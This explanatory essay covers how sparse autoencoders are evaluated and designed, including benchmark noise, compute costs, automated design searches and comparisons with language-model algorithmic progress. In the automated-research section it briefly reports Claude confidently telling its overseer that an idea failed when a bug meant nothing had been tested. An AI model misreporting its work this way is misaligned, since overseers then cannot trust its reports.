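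A small example shows why a low L0 causes this. Suppose A and B are perpendicular features of strength 1. Of the tokens that contain either, a quarter contain only A, a quarter only B, and half both. The SAE has a latent for each feature but can use only one per token. If the latents match the true directions, the squared error is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.50. If the B latent tilts 38 degrees towards A, the error rises to 0.38 on tokens with B alone but falls to 0.03 on tokens with both. The average drops to 0.11, so the SAE lowers its error by learning a B latent that points partly towards A.

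This resembles hedging, except that the SAE has both latents and can't use them together. As in hedging, the mixture can also be negative. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry could include a negative Harry Potter component.

This undermines the sparsity-reconstruction frontier as a test of latent quality. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features had 4.88. The trained SAE would look better on a frontier plot at any L0 below 11, even though the other SAE has the correct features.

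Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and sparse probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The comparisons of ReLU with TopK at an L0 of 80 and of BatchTopK with Matryoshka at an L0 of 40 may therefore both involve SAEs whose latents mix several features.

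The figure of 200 is uncertain, because a probe may benefit from extra active latents even if each one is less pure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked at how similar an SAE's decoder directions are to one another. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma, it was low over such a wide range of L0 values that it could rule out very small ones but not identify the best one. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be getting purer while others mixed more features.

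The choice of L0 also affects how designs rank. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly on sparse probing at a low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at a high L0, perhaps because each of its latents has its own threshold. A comparison at a single L0 can therefore miss a difference between designs or find one that doesn't hold at other values.

### Supervised probes as a baseline

Even a reliable ranking of SAEs would not show whether the best one is useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples of the subject model's activations, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary classifiers and then from the same five plus classifiers built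 on SAE latents.

On Gemma-2-9B, the SAE-based classifiers were selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new examples fell slightly. They also did not improve average performance when there were few training examples or one class was rare. Plain logistic regression did at least as well when the training data had wrong labels, and it usually did better on altered test data, such as prompts translated into another language. Increasing the SAE's width made little difference, while a higher L0 helped.

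Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who helped develop the Gated and JumpReLU designs, co-wrote the paper, so its results are hard to dismiss as an outsider's criticism. But the comparison gives supervised probes the labels they need. A main reason for training an SAE is to find concepts that nobody thought to label, and this experiment doesn't test that. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

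SynthSAEBench shows a similar gap. Supervised probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, against 0.88 for the best SAEs. The benchmark's features are directions by construction, so the gap can't be explained by networks failing to represent concepts as directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this as a reason to keep working on designs, though it doesn't show that a better SAE would do as well on a real model, where concepts might not be directions.

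### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues also asked how well an SAE scores when it can't learn properly. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part restricted to its random starting values. In one baseline the decoder directions stayed fixed, in another the encoder directions did, and in a third each decoder direction could move only up to about 37 degrees from its start. The results were surprisingly close to those of fully trained SAEs:

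| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. This is fair, but "match" overstates the reconstruction result. The restricted SAEs left 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the unrestricted ones, which is 40% more error. In the SAEBench collection, quadrupling a TopK SAE's width on Gemma reduced error by about 15%. At that rate, closing the gap would take roughly a sixteenfold increase in width.

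The "random" baselines are also partly trained. A direction that moves 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature it started perpendicular to, while random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude. Even when the decoder stays fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.

Some tests don't depend on the decoder, so good scores on them with a random decoder are unsurprising. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, which ruins its reconstructions, and the sparse probing and automated interpretability scores didn't change beyond noise. The causal editing result is harder to explain this way, because shuffling the decoder cut the RAVEL score from 0.697 to 0.290.

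The same experiment offers some defence of SAEs, because it shows that the tests can distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one. When Chanin replaced all of a trained SAE's weights with random ones and kept the same L0, the score fell from 0.881 to 0.745 on the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, from 0.790 to 0.694 on automated interpretability, and from 0.697 to 0.291 on RAVEL. But a sparse probing score of 0.75, which might look respectable alone, is about what random weights score.

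### Which comparisons hold up

The advantage of newer designs over ReLU is far larger than the noise. On Pythia, TopK had 37–42% less reconstruction error than ReLU at the same width and L0, and reconstruction error is the most repeatable measure in the audit. The newer designs probably also learn better latents, because ReLU did worst on RAVEL and absorption in SAEBench, as well as on SCR and TPP.

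The differences between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU don't support a similar claim. On Gemma, the reconstruction errors of JumpReLU and TopK differed by about 2%. That gap may be real, but results from SAEBench and SynthSAEBench give no reason to expect more interpretable latents from the design with the lower error. TopK's large lead on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data is the exception, and it would need to be confirmed on a language model.

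Matryoshka is probably better than BatchTopK where concepts are nested. Its absorption rate was about a tenth of BatchTopK's, and seed noise is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the audit didn't measure the noise in that test. Finer design choices, such as the number of prefixes, are much less certain because most of the evidence for them comes from small differences, often on SCR or TPP.

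The decline in SCR is no longer good evidence that wider SAEs have worse latents, but the increase in absorption and the loss of sensitivity don't depend on SCR. Automated interpretability was 0.019 higher in the wider of the two Gemma Scope SAEs, only slightly more than the 0.016 difference needed when comparing single scores.

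## What does it cost to find a better design?

Someone has to think of a new design, test it on small SAEs and then train it at full size. The costs of these steps differ by several orders of magnitude, and noisy benchmarks make the tests on small SAEs more expensive than they look.

### One dollar to train, a thousand to test

In early 2025, Adam Karvonen, a lead author of SAEBench, estimated in a comment on the benchmark's announcement that $1 of compute trains six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, one for each of six L0 values, with about 16,000 latents and 200 million tokens. The estimate includes producing the activations. Karvonen thought this was enough to validate ideas like BatchTopK and Matryoshka. He also expected SAE design to be a good early target for automated research, because AI agents could afford to try many ideas.

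Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, puts the compute for a proper test of one change on language models at over $1,000. Much of the difference comes from repetition. SAEBench scores vary between training runs, so a test needs several random seeds at several L0 values. If s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between two designs, the usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting it is

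Runs per design ≈ 16 × (s/δ)²

Confirming a difference as large as s therefore takes 16 runs of each design, or $32 at Karvonen's price with all six L0 values. Confirming one a quarter as large takes 256 runs of each, or $512. Scoring all these SAEs and repeating the test on a second subject model could easily bring the total above $1,000. So small improvements cost the most to confirm, and most improvements since TopK have been small.

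### The price of a large release

Karvonen's six SAEs take about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, including the activations. We can use this to put a rough price on larger runs:

| Training run | Size | Operations | Price at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's trial | 6 SAEs, 16,384 latents, 200 million tokens | 9 × 10¹⁷ | $1 |
| One wide Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma-2-2B | 524,288 latents, 8 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | $130 |
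| OpenAI's largest SAE on GPT-4 | 16 million latents, 40 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | $20,000 |
| All of Gemma Scope | More than 400 SAEs | 6 × 10²² | $70,000 |

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the token count for the Gemma Scope SAE. The total for the collection uses Shi and colleagues' figure of 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

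The GPT-4 figure is the least certain. OpenAI hasn't published the number of dimensions in GPT-4's activations, so the table assumes 2,304, as in Gemma-2-2B, though the real number is probably several times higher. On the other hand, the software that Gao and colleagues wrote to skip zeros saves up to a factor of six. The estimate also leaves out the compute for running GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. None of the prices include salaries or failed runs.

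Even so, a $1,000 test would add only about 1.5% to the price of a collection like Gemma Scope. A design from small experiments can also reach a large release quickly. Gemma Scope 2 adopted the Matryoshka loss a year after the first Matryoshka SAEs, and it covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

### Two days of automated research

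Chanin's estimate of $1,000 comes from a March 2026 report on an attempt to automate the search for better designs. He told Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to improve the scores on the synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench. A simple loop repeatedly restarted Claude with the same instructions. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas in the instructions.

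Training one SAE on this benchmark takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU, so one GPU can train about 70 a day. The scores rose quickly:

| Score | Best earlier SAE | After one night | After about another day | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (firing on the right features) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MCC (alignment with the true directions) | 0.78 | Not reported | 0.84 | 0.87 |

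The ceiling for F1 is the score of supervised probes, and the ceiling for MCC is the score Chanin got by training a decoder of the same width on the features' true activations. Claude's final SAE matched the probes on F1 and closed about two thirds of the gap to the ceiling on MCC.

Five changes produced these gains, and Claude thought of only some of them:

| Change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
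| Start training with a high k and lower it gradually | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the middle Matryoshka prefixes from training the latents in smaller ones | An option in Chanin's code, which he suggested |
| Sort latents by how often they fire before forming the Matryoshka prefixes | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |
| Correct the first encoding with a second pass | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
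| Give more weight to examples with a large loss | Claude, from a paper on finding rare concepts |

Chanin calls the last change very minor and says the second pass added a few percentage points. He gives no figures for the other changes, so we can't tell how much of the total gain came from Claude's own ideas.

Claude also needed supervision. In one round, the experiment tested nothing because of a bug, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. It tended to keep building on its first successes, so Chanin had to push it towards different ideas.

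### One corrective step

The 2010 paper, by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, is about sparse coding, the older field from which SAEs developed. Classical sparse coding algorithms estimate which directions are active, then repeatedly find what the estimate leaves unexplained and correct it. Gregor and LeCun's method, LISTA, learns the matrices for these corrections from data. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), LISTA needs 10–20 steps to match a classical algorithm that takes more than 100. An ordinary SAE encoder is equivalent to LISTA with a single step, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

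Claude added one partial step to a BatchTopK encoder:

1. Encode as usual: h = E(x − c) + b and z = BatchTopK(h).
2. Find what the first code leaves unexplained: r = x − c − Dz.
3. Pass this remainder through the encoder matrix and add a fraction of the result to the signals: h′ = h + 0.3 × Er.
4. Select the active latents again: z′ = BatchTopK(h′).

In the colour example, interference cancelled green's signal in the mixture of red and green, so the TopK reconstruction was (1.5, 0) and the error was 0.75. The remainder is (0, 0.87), which gives a signal of 0.75 for green and 0 for red. Adding 0.3 times this signal raises the green latent from 0 to 0.23 and lowers the error to 0.46. Repeating the step many times would bring the latents to their true strengths of 2 for red and 1 for green.

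On the benchmark, SAEs with more than three correction steps, or with separate matrices for each step, explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Chanin thinks the extra freedom lets an SAE exploit correlations and accidental overlaps between directions. Matching Pursuit, another iterative encoder, had the same problem on this benchmark.

### Language models and the danger of climbing noise

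The corrective step seems to break SAEs on language models when the factor is set to 0.3. With smaller values, Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. His tests of the changes on SAEBench were also inconclusive, because the measures often moved in opposite directions. He thinks sorting latents by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but proving it would take training many more SAEs.

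He doesn't explain the failure at 0.3, but overshooting is one possibility. If ten active latents have nearly the same direction, each adds 0.3 of the remainder along it, and together they add about three times what was missing. Classical algorithms avoid this by taking smaller steps when directions overlap more. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give such a limit on step size for the classical method they describe. A factor that suits one synthetic dataset could therefore be too large for a language model.

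Commenters on the report objected more generally that an agent that tries many ideas and keeps whatever scores highest will also keep some that were just lucky. One commenter had seen this in an automated search for better probes, where a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness". The probe project used separate data for its main results.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole rise in F1. Among 70 equally good SAEs, the best would on average score about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. For luck alone to produce a gain of 0.09, the standard deviation of F1 between runs would have to be nearly 0.04, which seems like a lot for a benchmark that can generate unlimited test data. But luck could easily explain a minor gain like the one from reweighting the loss.

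Overfitting to the benchmark is harder to rule out. Every experiment used the same synthetic model, so a change could give a repeatable gain on that model but not on others. Chanin suspects some overfitting happened and planned to build a set of synthetic models with different properties.

Another commenter had run Claude agents on the same task two weeks earlier and reported an F1 of 0.989, higher than the supervised probes. Their method filters the latents after encoding. It measures how much of each active latent's direction the other latents leave unexplained, and switches the latent off if the amount is too small. This removed about a third of the active latents. The commenter hadn't tested it on SAEBench either. The two searches reached such high scores with different methods, which suggests that the benchmark had plenty of room for easy gains, but not that the gains would carry over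 to language models.

### An automated search on real activations

Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, has since run automated searches on language models. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents five research tasks, including improving a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents. The SAEs were trained on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with L0 targets of 32 and 128. Each search had 20 rounds of up to an hour on two H100 GPUs, or at most 40 GPU-hours.

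The paper describes the search whose write-up an AI reviewer scored highest. In that search, Claude Opus 5 also replaced the single encoding pass with two rounds of fitting the remainder, followed by four learned corrections. Reconstruction error was 29–54% lower than for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data.

The protocol guards against lucky results better than Chanin's did. After the search, the chosen SAE was retrained with at least two new seeds and tested on text that the search hadn't used. But the search score measured reconstruction, and Lange and colleagues report that the new SAE did worse on a test of targeted edits. They conclude that its lower reconstruction error doesn't establish that it is more interpretable.

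The new SAE also took about 40 times as long to train. Judging by how fast TopK's error on Gemma falls between 4,096 and 16,384 latents in SAEBench, a TopK SAE would need to be about nine times as wide to cut error by 29%, and well over 100 times as wide to cut it by 54%. For the 29% reduction, training a wider TopK SAE would take less time. This comparison is rough because the SAEs in the final evaluation trained on only about 2 million tokens.

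Both searches led to the same old idea but developed it differently. Chanin's benchmark measured how well a design recovered the true features, and one partial correction worked best. Sakana's score was based on low error, and the agent replaced the single encoding pass with six steps. Chanin had found that additional steps can lower the error while making the features worse, so the difference in scores may explain why the searches produced different designs.

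### Do repetitive encoders work on language models?

Nobody seems to have published a decisive test of Claude's corrective step on language models. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues, who include Chanin, still described the results of repetitive encoding on language models as mixed. Their method, BeFOND, did better. It replaces the trained encoder with a guess that it updates repeatedly, so a latent that explains part of the activation reduces the evidence for others that overlap with it. It also changes how the decoder learns, so that features aren't learned more slowly just because they are rare.

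They compared BeFOND with other designs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 524,288 latents:

| SAE | Training tokens | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best ordinary SAE with the same data | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

In the middle row, Matryoshka has the best sparse probing score and BatchTopK has the best RAVEL score. These tests were among the few that reliably distinguished similar SAEs in Chanin's audit. BeFOND's lead is much larger than the variation between seeds (three for BeFOND and five for the ordinary designs).

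BeFOND doesn't test Claude's change alone, because it also replaces the decoder's learning rule and uses latents that are either on or off. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that the learning rule matters. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave a trained SAE an iterative encoder but kept its decoder, and the gap in feature recovery didn't close. The comparison also matches training tokens but not compute, and BeFOND needs more compute per token.

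Speed could limit where people use such encoders. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the decoders of SAEs fixed and replaced their encoders with a classical algorithm. For the most compressed decoders, loss recovered rose by 0.07 on a Qwen model and 0.12 on a Llama model. But the algorithm processed 13,000 tokens per second on one GPU, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder. That speed may be acceptable for studying a small sample of text, but it is too slow for monitoring a busy model.

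### Why good tests were the scarce part

Ideas and training compute were both easy to come by in Chanin's experiment. The main idea, LISTA, had been published 16 years earlier, and a commenter pointed out that interpretability researchers were already trying similar algorithms in 2024. Chanin hadn't heard of LISTA, so Claude's broad knowledge helped, but an expert in sparse coding might have suggested it too. Each training attempt took 20 minutes on one GPU.

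Chanin lacked an affordable and trustworthy test on language models. For an independent researcher, part of the problem is money, because $1,000 is a lot to spend on one uncertain idea. A company that can train Gemma Scope can afford more runs, but they only make a score more precise. They can't show whether the score rewards the right thing, which was the problem with reconstruction error in Sakana's search.

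Better tests would also reduce the number of runs each trial needs. By the rule above, halving the noise cuts that number to a quarter. In Chanin's audit, moving from 5 to 113 datasets shrank the smallest reliable difference on sparse probing by a factor of almost nine. If scoring were the only source of noise, about 75 times fewer runs would be needed, but training runs also vary, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

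## Does interpretability depend on ideas more than language models do?

Progress in both SAEs and language models depends on ideas. New SAE designs can come from experiments that take minutes on one GPU. Better methods have also saved language model developers a great deal of compute, and researchers have tried to measure how much.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Suppose a developer trains a new language model with 100 times the compute of an older one, using methods that need only a tenth as much compute for the same performance. With the old methods, matching the new model would have taken 1,000 times the original compute. Researchers call this total the growth in effective compute:

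Growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × efficiency gain

The contributions of compute and algorithms multiply, so each one's share of the credit is proportional to its logarithm. Compute contributed a factor of 100 and algorithms a factor of 10, so compute gets two thirds of the credit.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's loss falls as it gets more weights and training tokens, and each passing year has the same effect as multiplying each of these by a constant factor. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.7 a year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3).

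Extended over 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues' estimates imply an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also averaged each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could have been added, and attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

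These shares are rough. No pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000 times, and the effects of compute and methods are hard to separate because both improved together. The current split is also uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about 5 times a year and efficiency 2–6 times. Compute would account for 70% of the progress if efficiency doubles each year, but only 47% if it improves sixfold.

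### Why the estimates differ so much

Two estimates from late 2025 are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods, including the training data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

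The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate rises to 9 if we use the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several scores, the analysis finds the models that reached it with the least training compute so far and fits a line through them over time. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives a factor of about 60. Individual lines range from 2 to 30,000, and the author's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

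Catch-up is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable. In one example from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a Qwen model outperformed a model released 7.5 months earlier, despite using about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model also used many more tokens in its answers, and training compute doesn't include the compute used to generate them. A commenter added that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks.

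Some of the algorithmic progress in these estimates comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. With both, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is much less than the product of the two separate gains, 44.

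| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for the same prediction loss | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for the same capability score | 6 times | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Least compute yet for the same benchmark score | 16–60 times | 2–200 |
| Patel and Han | Compute for the same benchmark score, in small models | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 |

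The narrow range in the last row covers only one standard deviation, and Patel and Han say the true uncertainty is larger because they tuned the recipes only to a limited extent.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho estimates the current rate at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says this guess might change from day to day. Ho also accepts the criticism that the 2024 formula treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth much slower or faster.

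Several other estimates are close to a factor of 3 or 4 per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, but one is for training compute and another is for the price of running a finished model, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three measurements of the same quantity would be. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the agreement more weight and combines training and running costs into one rate.

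### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the gain could come from two ideas whose value grows with compute, rather than from the steady supply of new ideas that a yearly rate suggests. The paper compared the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

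At small scale, all the changes tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 relative to the LSTM. Multiplying the savings from separate tests would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Most individual changes saved less than a factor of 2. But the Transformer's advantage grew for larger models trained to a lower loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at one loss level and 29 times as much at a lower one.

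They extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023:

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The top two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the total works out to a factor of about 2.1 a year. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure in the 2024 paper. Gundlach and colleagues think better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the difference, as could an error in their extrapolation.

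In these results, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline. When a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers is trained with increasing compute, their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at 2 times that of an ordinary Transformer, which amounts to no progress. Extra compute keeps increasing the benefit of an old idea, and this can be mistaken for a series of new ideas.

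The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ operations to the 2023 budgets, so a slightly different slope would change the result a lot. Epoch AI also notes that models recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends measuring efficiency at several scales, because existing estimates assume that a better algorithm helps equally at all of them.

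### The case for ideas over compute in SAEs

The argument that SAE quality depends more on ideas has three premises:

1. One design change was worth a large factor of width.
2. Extra width makes some qualities of the latents worse.
3. A new training objective improved those qualities.

If all three hold, more compute can't replace better ideas, and may even do harm without them.

To match a TopK SAE, a ReLU SAE would have to be more than 4 times as wide on Gemma-2-2B and more than 16 times as wide on Pythia-160M. This is good evidence that ideas matter for reconstruction, but it doesn't show that they matter more for SAEs than for language models. The Transformer's estimated saving is much larger, and most later changes in both fields were small. TopK's advantage over ReLU also tends to grow with scale, as the Transformer's does over the LSTM.

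The gain may not recur either, because it came from removing a known source of error, the L1 penalty, from a crude baseline. Yin and colleagues showed that retraining finished ReLU SAEs gave much of the same benefit but added little to TopK SAEs.

How fast progress looks therefore depends on the period. A factor of 4 within about a year of the first SAE papers is faster than the 2.7 times a year for language models. Spread over the three years from autumn 2023 to autumn 2026, the same factor is only 1.6 times a year, and the factor of 16 on Pythia is 2.5 times a year. Both factors are lower bounds, because ReLU SAEs never matched the newer designs at the widths tested. They also exclude the compute that the Switch design saved.

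Wider SAEs have more feature absorption and less sensitive latents, but they do better on automated interpretability, so width is harmful only for some purposes.

Rare concepts are the best argument for compute. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, covering a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens takes about a billion live latents. Training that many on Gemma-2-2B with 40 billion tokens would take about 10²⁴ operations in a straightforward implementation, more than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Even then, the concept would appear only about 40 times in the training data. A better design can keep more latents alive or reduce the compute needed to train each one, but no design has been shown to cover such concepts without a dictionary that wide.

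The Matryoshka design, which changes the training objective, sharply reduced absorption at the same width and L0. It also recovered the true features best on SynthSAEBench. Its results there were weaker at low L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents that better training might prevent. But it did badly on synthetic data without a hierarchy, so the claim that the new objective helps is well supported for absorption and less so for the quality of latents in general.

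Matryoshka's advantage also grows with width, so here the idea makes compute more useful. A team that tried Matryoshka only on narrow SAEs would have underestimated it. Widening BatchTopK SAEs would have increased feature absorption.

### What small subject models can't settle

Most design comparisons use GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or Gemma 2 2B, and the largest subject model in the main comparisons is Gemma 2 9B. Even Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on GPT-4, compared TopK with other designs on GPT-2 small.

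This could bias the argument in either direction. If good SAE designs behave like the Transformer, their gains on frontier models could be much larger than those in published tests. Some designs could also look useless in small tests but work well at larger scale, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues raise for language models. But a design that outperforms others on Pythia may do worse than them on a frontier model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on language model ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

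Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training on Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which shows that the method is practical at that size. To measure its advantage there, researchers would have to train a matched set of ordinary SAEs and compare the two methods at several widths and subject model sizes.

### Why the two kinds of loss differ

A compute-equivalent gain compares two methods at the same quality. It gives one useful number only if people accept the measure of quality and scores on it keep improving with compute. If scores stop improving, the old method might never match the new one, however much compute it gets.

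Language models come fairly close to meeting both conditions. Prediction loss falls with compute, and capability broadly rises as loss falls. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 analysis, the capability score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. That single score also predicted results on individual benchmarks well, explaining 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people.

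The link between loss and capability isn't exact. In one of Patel and Han's comparisons, the newer NeoX recipe had a lower loss on held-out text than the GPT-2 recipe but a worse benchmark score, possibly because of noise. Models also have different strengths. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. A single figure for language models therefore hides some differences, but it still measures something developers want more of.

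Reconstruction error is much more weakly related to what people want from SAEs. The newer designs improved both reconstruction and the latents over ReLU, but Matryoshka improved the latents while making reconstruction worse, and Matching Pursuit did the opposite on synthetic data.

We can see the problem by asking how wide a BatchTopK SAE would have to be to match the Matryoshka SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

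| Measure | BatchTopK width needed, relative to Matryoshka |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | About 0.4–0.8 times |
| Automated interpretability | About the same |
| Feature absorption | No wider SAE is likely to match it |

The last row has no number because widening a BatchTopK SAE usually increases absorption. Narrowing it might eventually bring absorption down to Matryoshka's level, but the SAE would then lose rare concepts and mix more of the correlated ones, so it would make no sense to count the smaller size as a compute saving.

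Someone who needs accurate reconstructions would prefer BatchTopK, and someone who needs a latent for a general concept to fire on every instance of it would prefer Matryoshka. A single compute-equivalent figure for SAE quality, such as an average of the three rows, would mostly reflect how much weight its author gave to each goal. Width-equivalent gains in reconstruction error are still meaningful, as long as nobody reads them as gains in interpretability.

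Squared error is the most precise measure, but one of the least suitable for this purpose. It ranked four similar Matryoshka variants in the same order with every training seed, whereas Chanin found that on several tests of latent quality, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

### If ideas, compute or measurement is the constraint

If ideas are the main constraint, small groups can lead the field, and more researchers or AI agents should produce better SAEs without making them wider. Matryoshka SAEs fit this picture, since two projects developed them separately and they needed only about 50% more training time. But candidate designs now seem easy to produce. Chanin's and Sakana's automated searches each found large gains on their own scores within days, and neither established that its latents were better on a language model.

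If compute is the main constraint, the best SAEs will come from companies that can train very wide ones on their own frontier models. Anything that limits compute would then slow progress in both interpretability and language models. It could also slow the discovery of new designs, because ideas that work only at scale would never look promising in a small trial. Compute is most likely to be the main constraint for rare concepts. A large company could still afford the training, though. At the price Karvonen used to estimate that six small SAEs would cost $1, the SAE with a billion latents would cost about $1.2 million, plus the compute for running the subject model.

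If measurement is the main constraint, more ideas and more compute will mostly produce SAEs that nobody can rank. As Chanin describes it, researchers make many small comparisons, and later work builds on whichever variant won. The small gains add up if the tests are reliable, but otherwise researchers build on variants that only look better and drop some that are better. Money would then be better spent on larger test sets, repeated training runs and synthetic benchmarks with different kinds of features than on wider SAEs.

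This has already affected SAE research. In the first version of SAEBench, ReLU appeared to lead on absorption, but better training reversed that result. Language model developers can more easily compare two architectures on the same text, because prediction loss is fairly precise and takes little compute to measure at every scale. They still took years to work out how to balance model size against training data.
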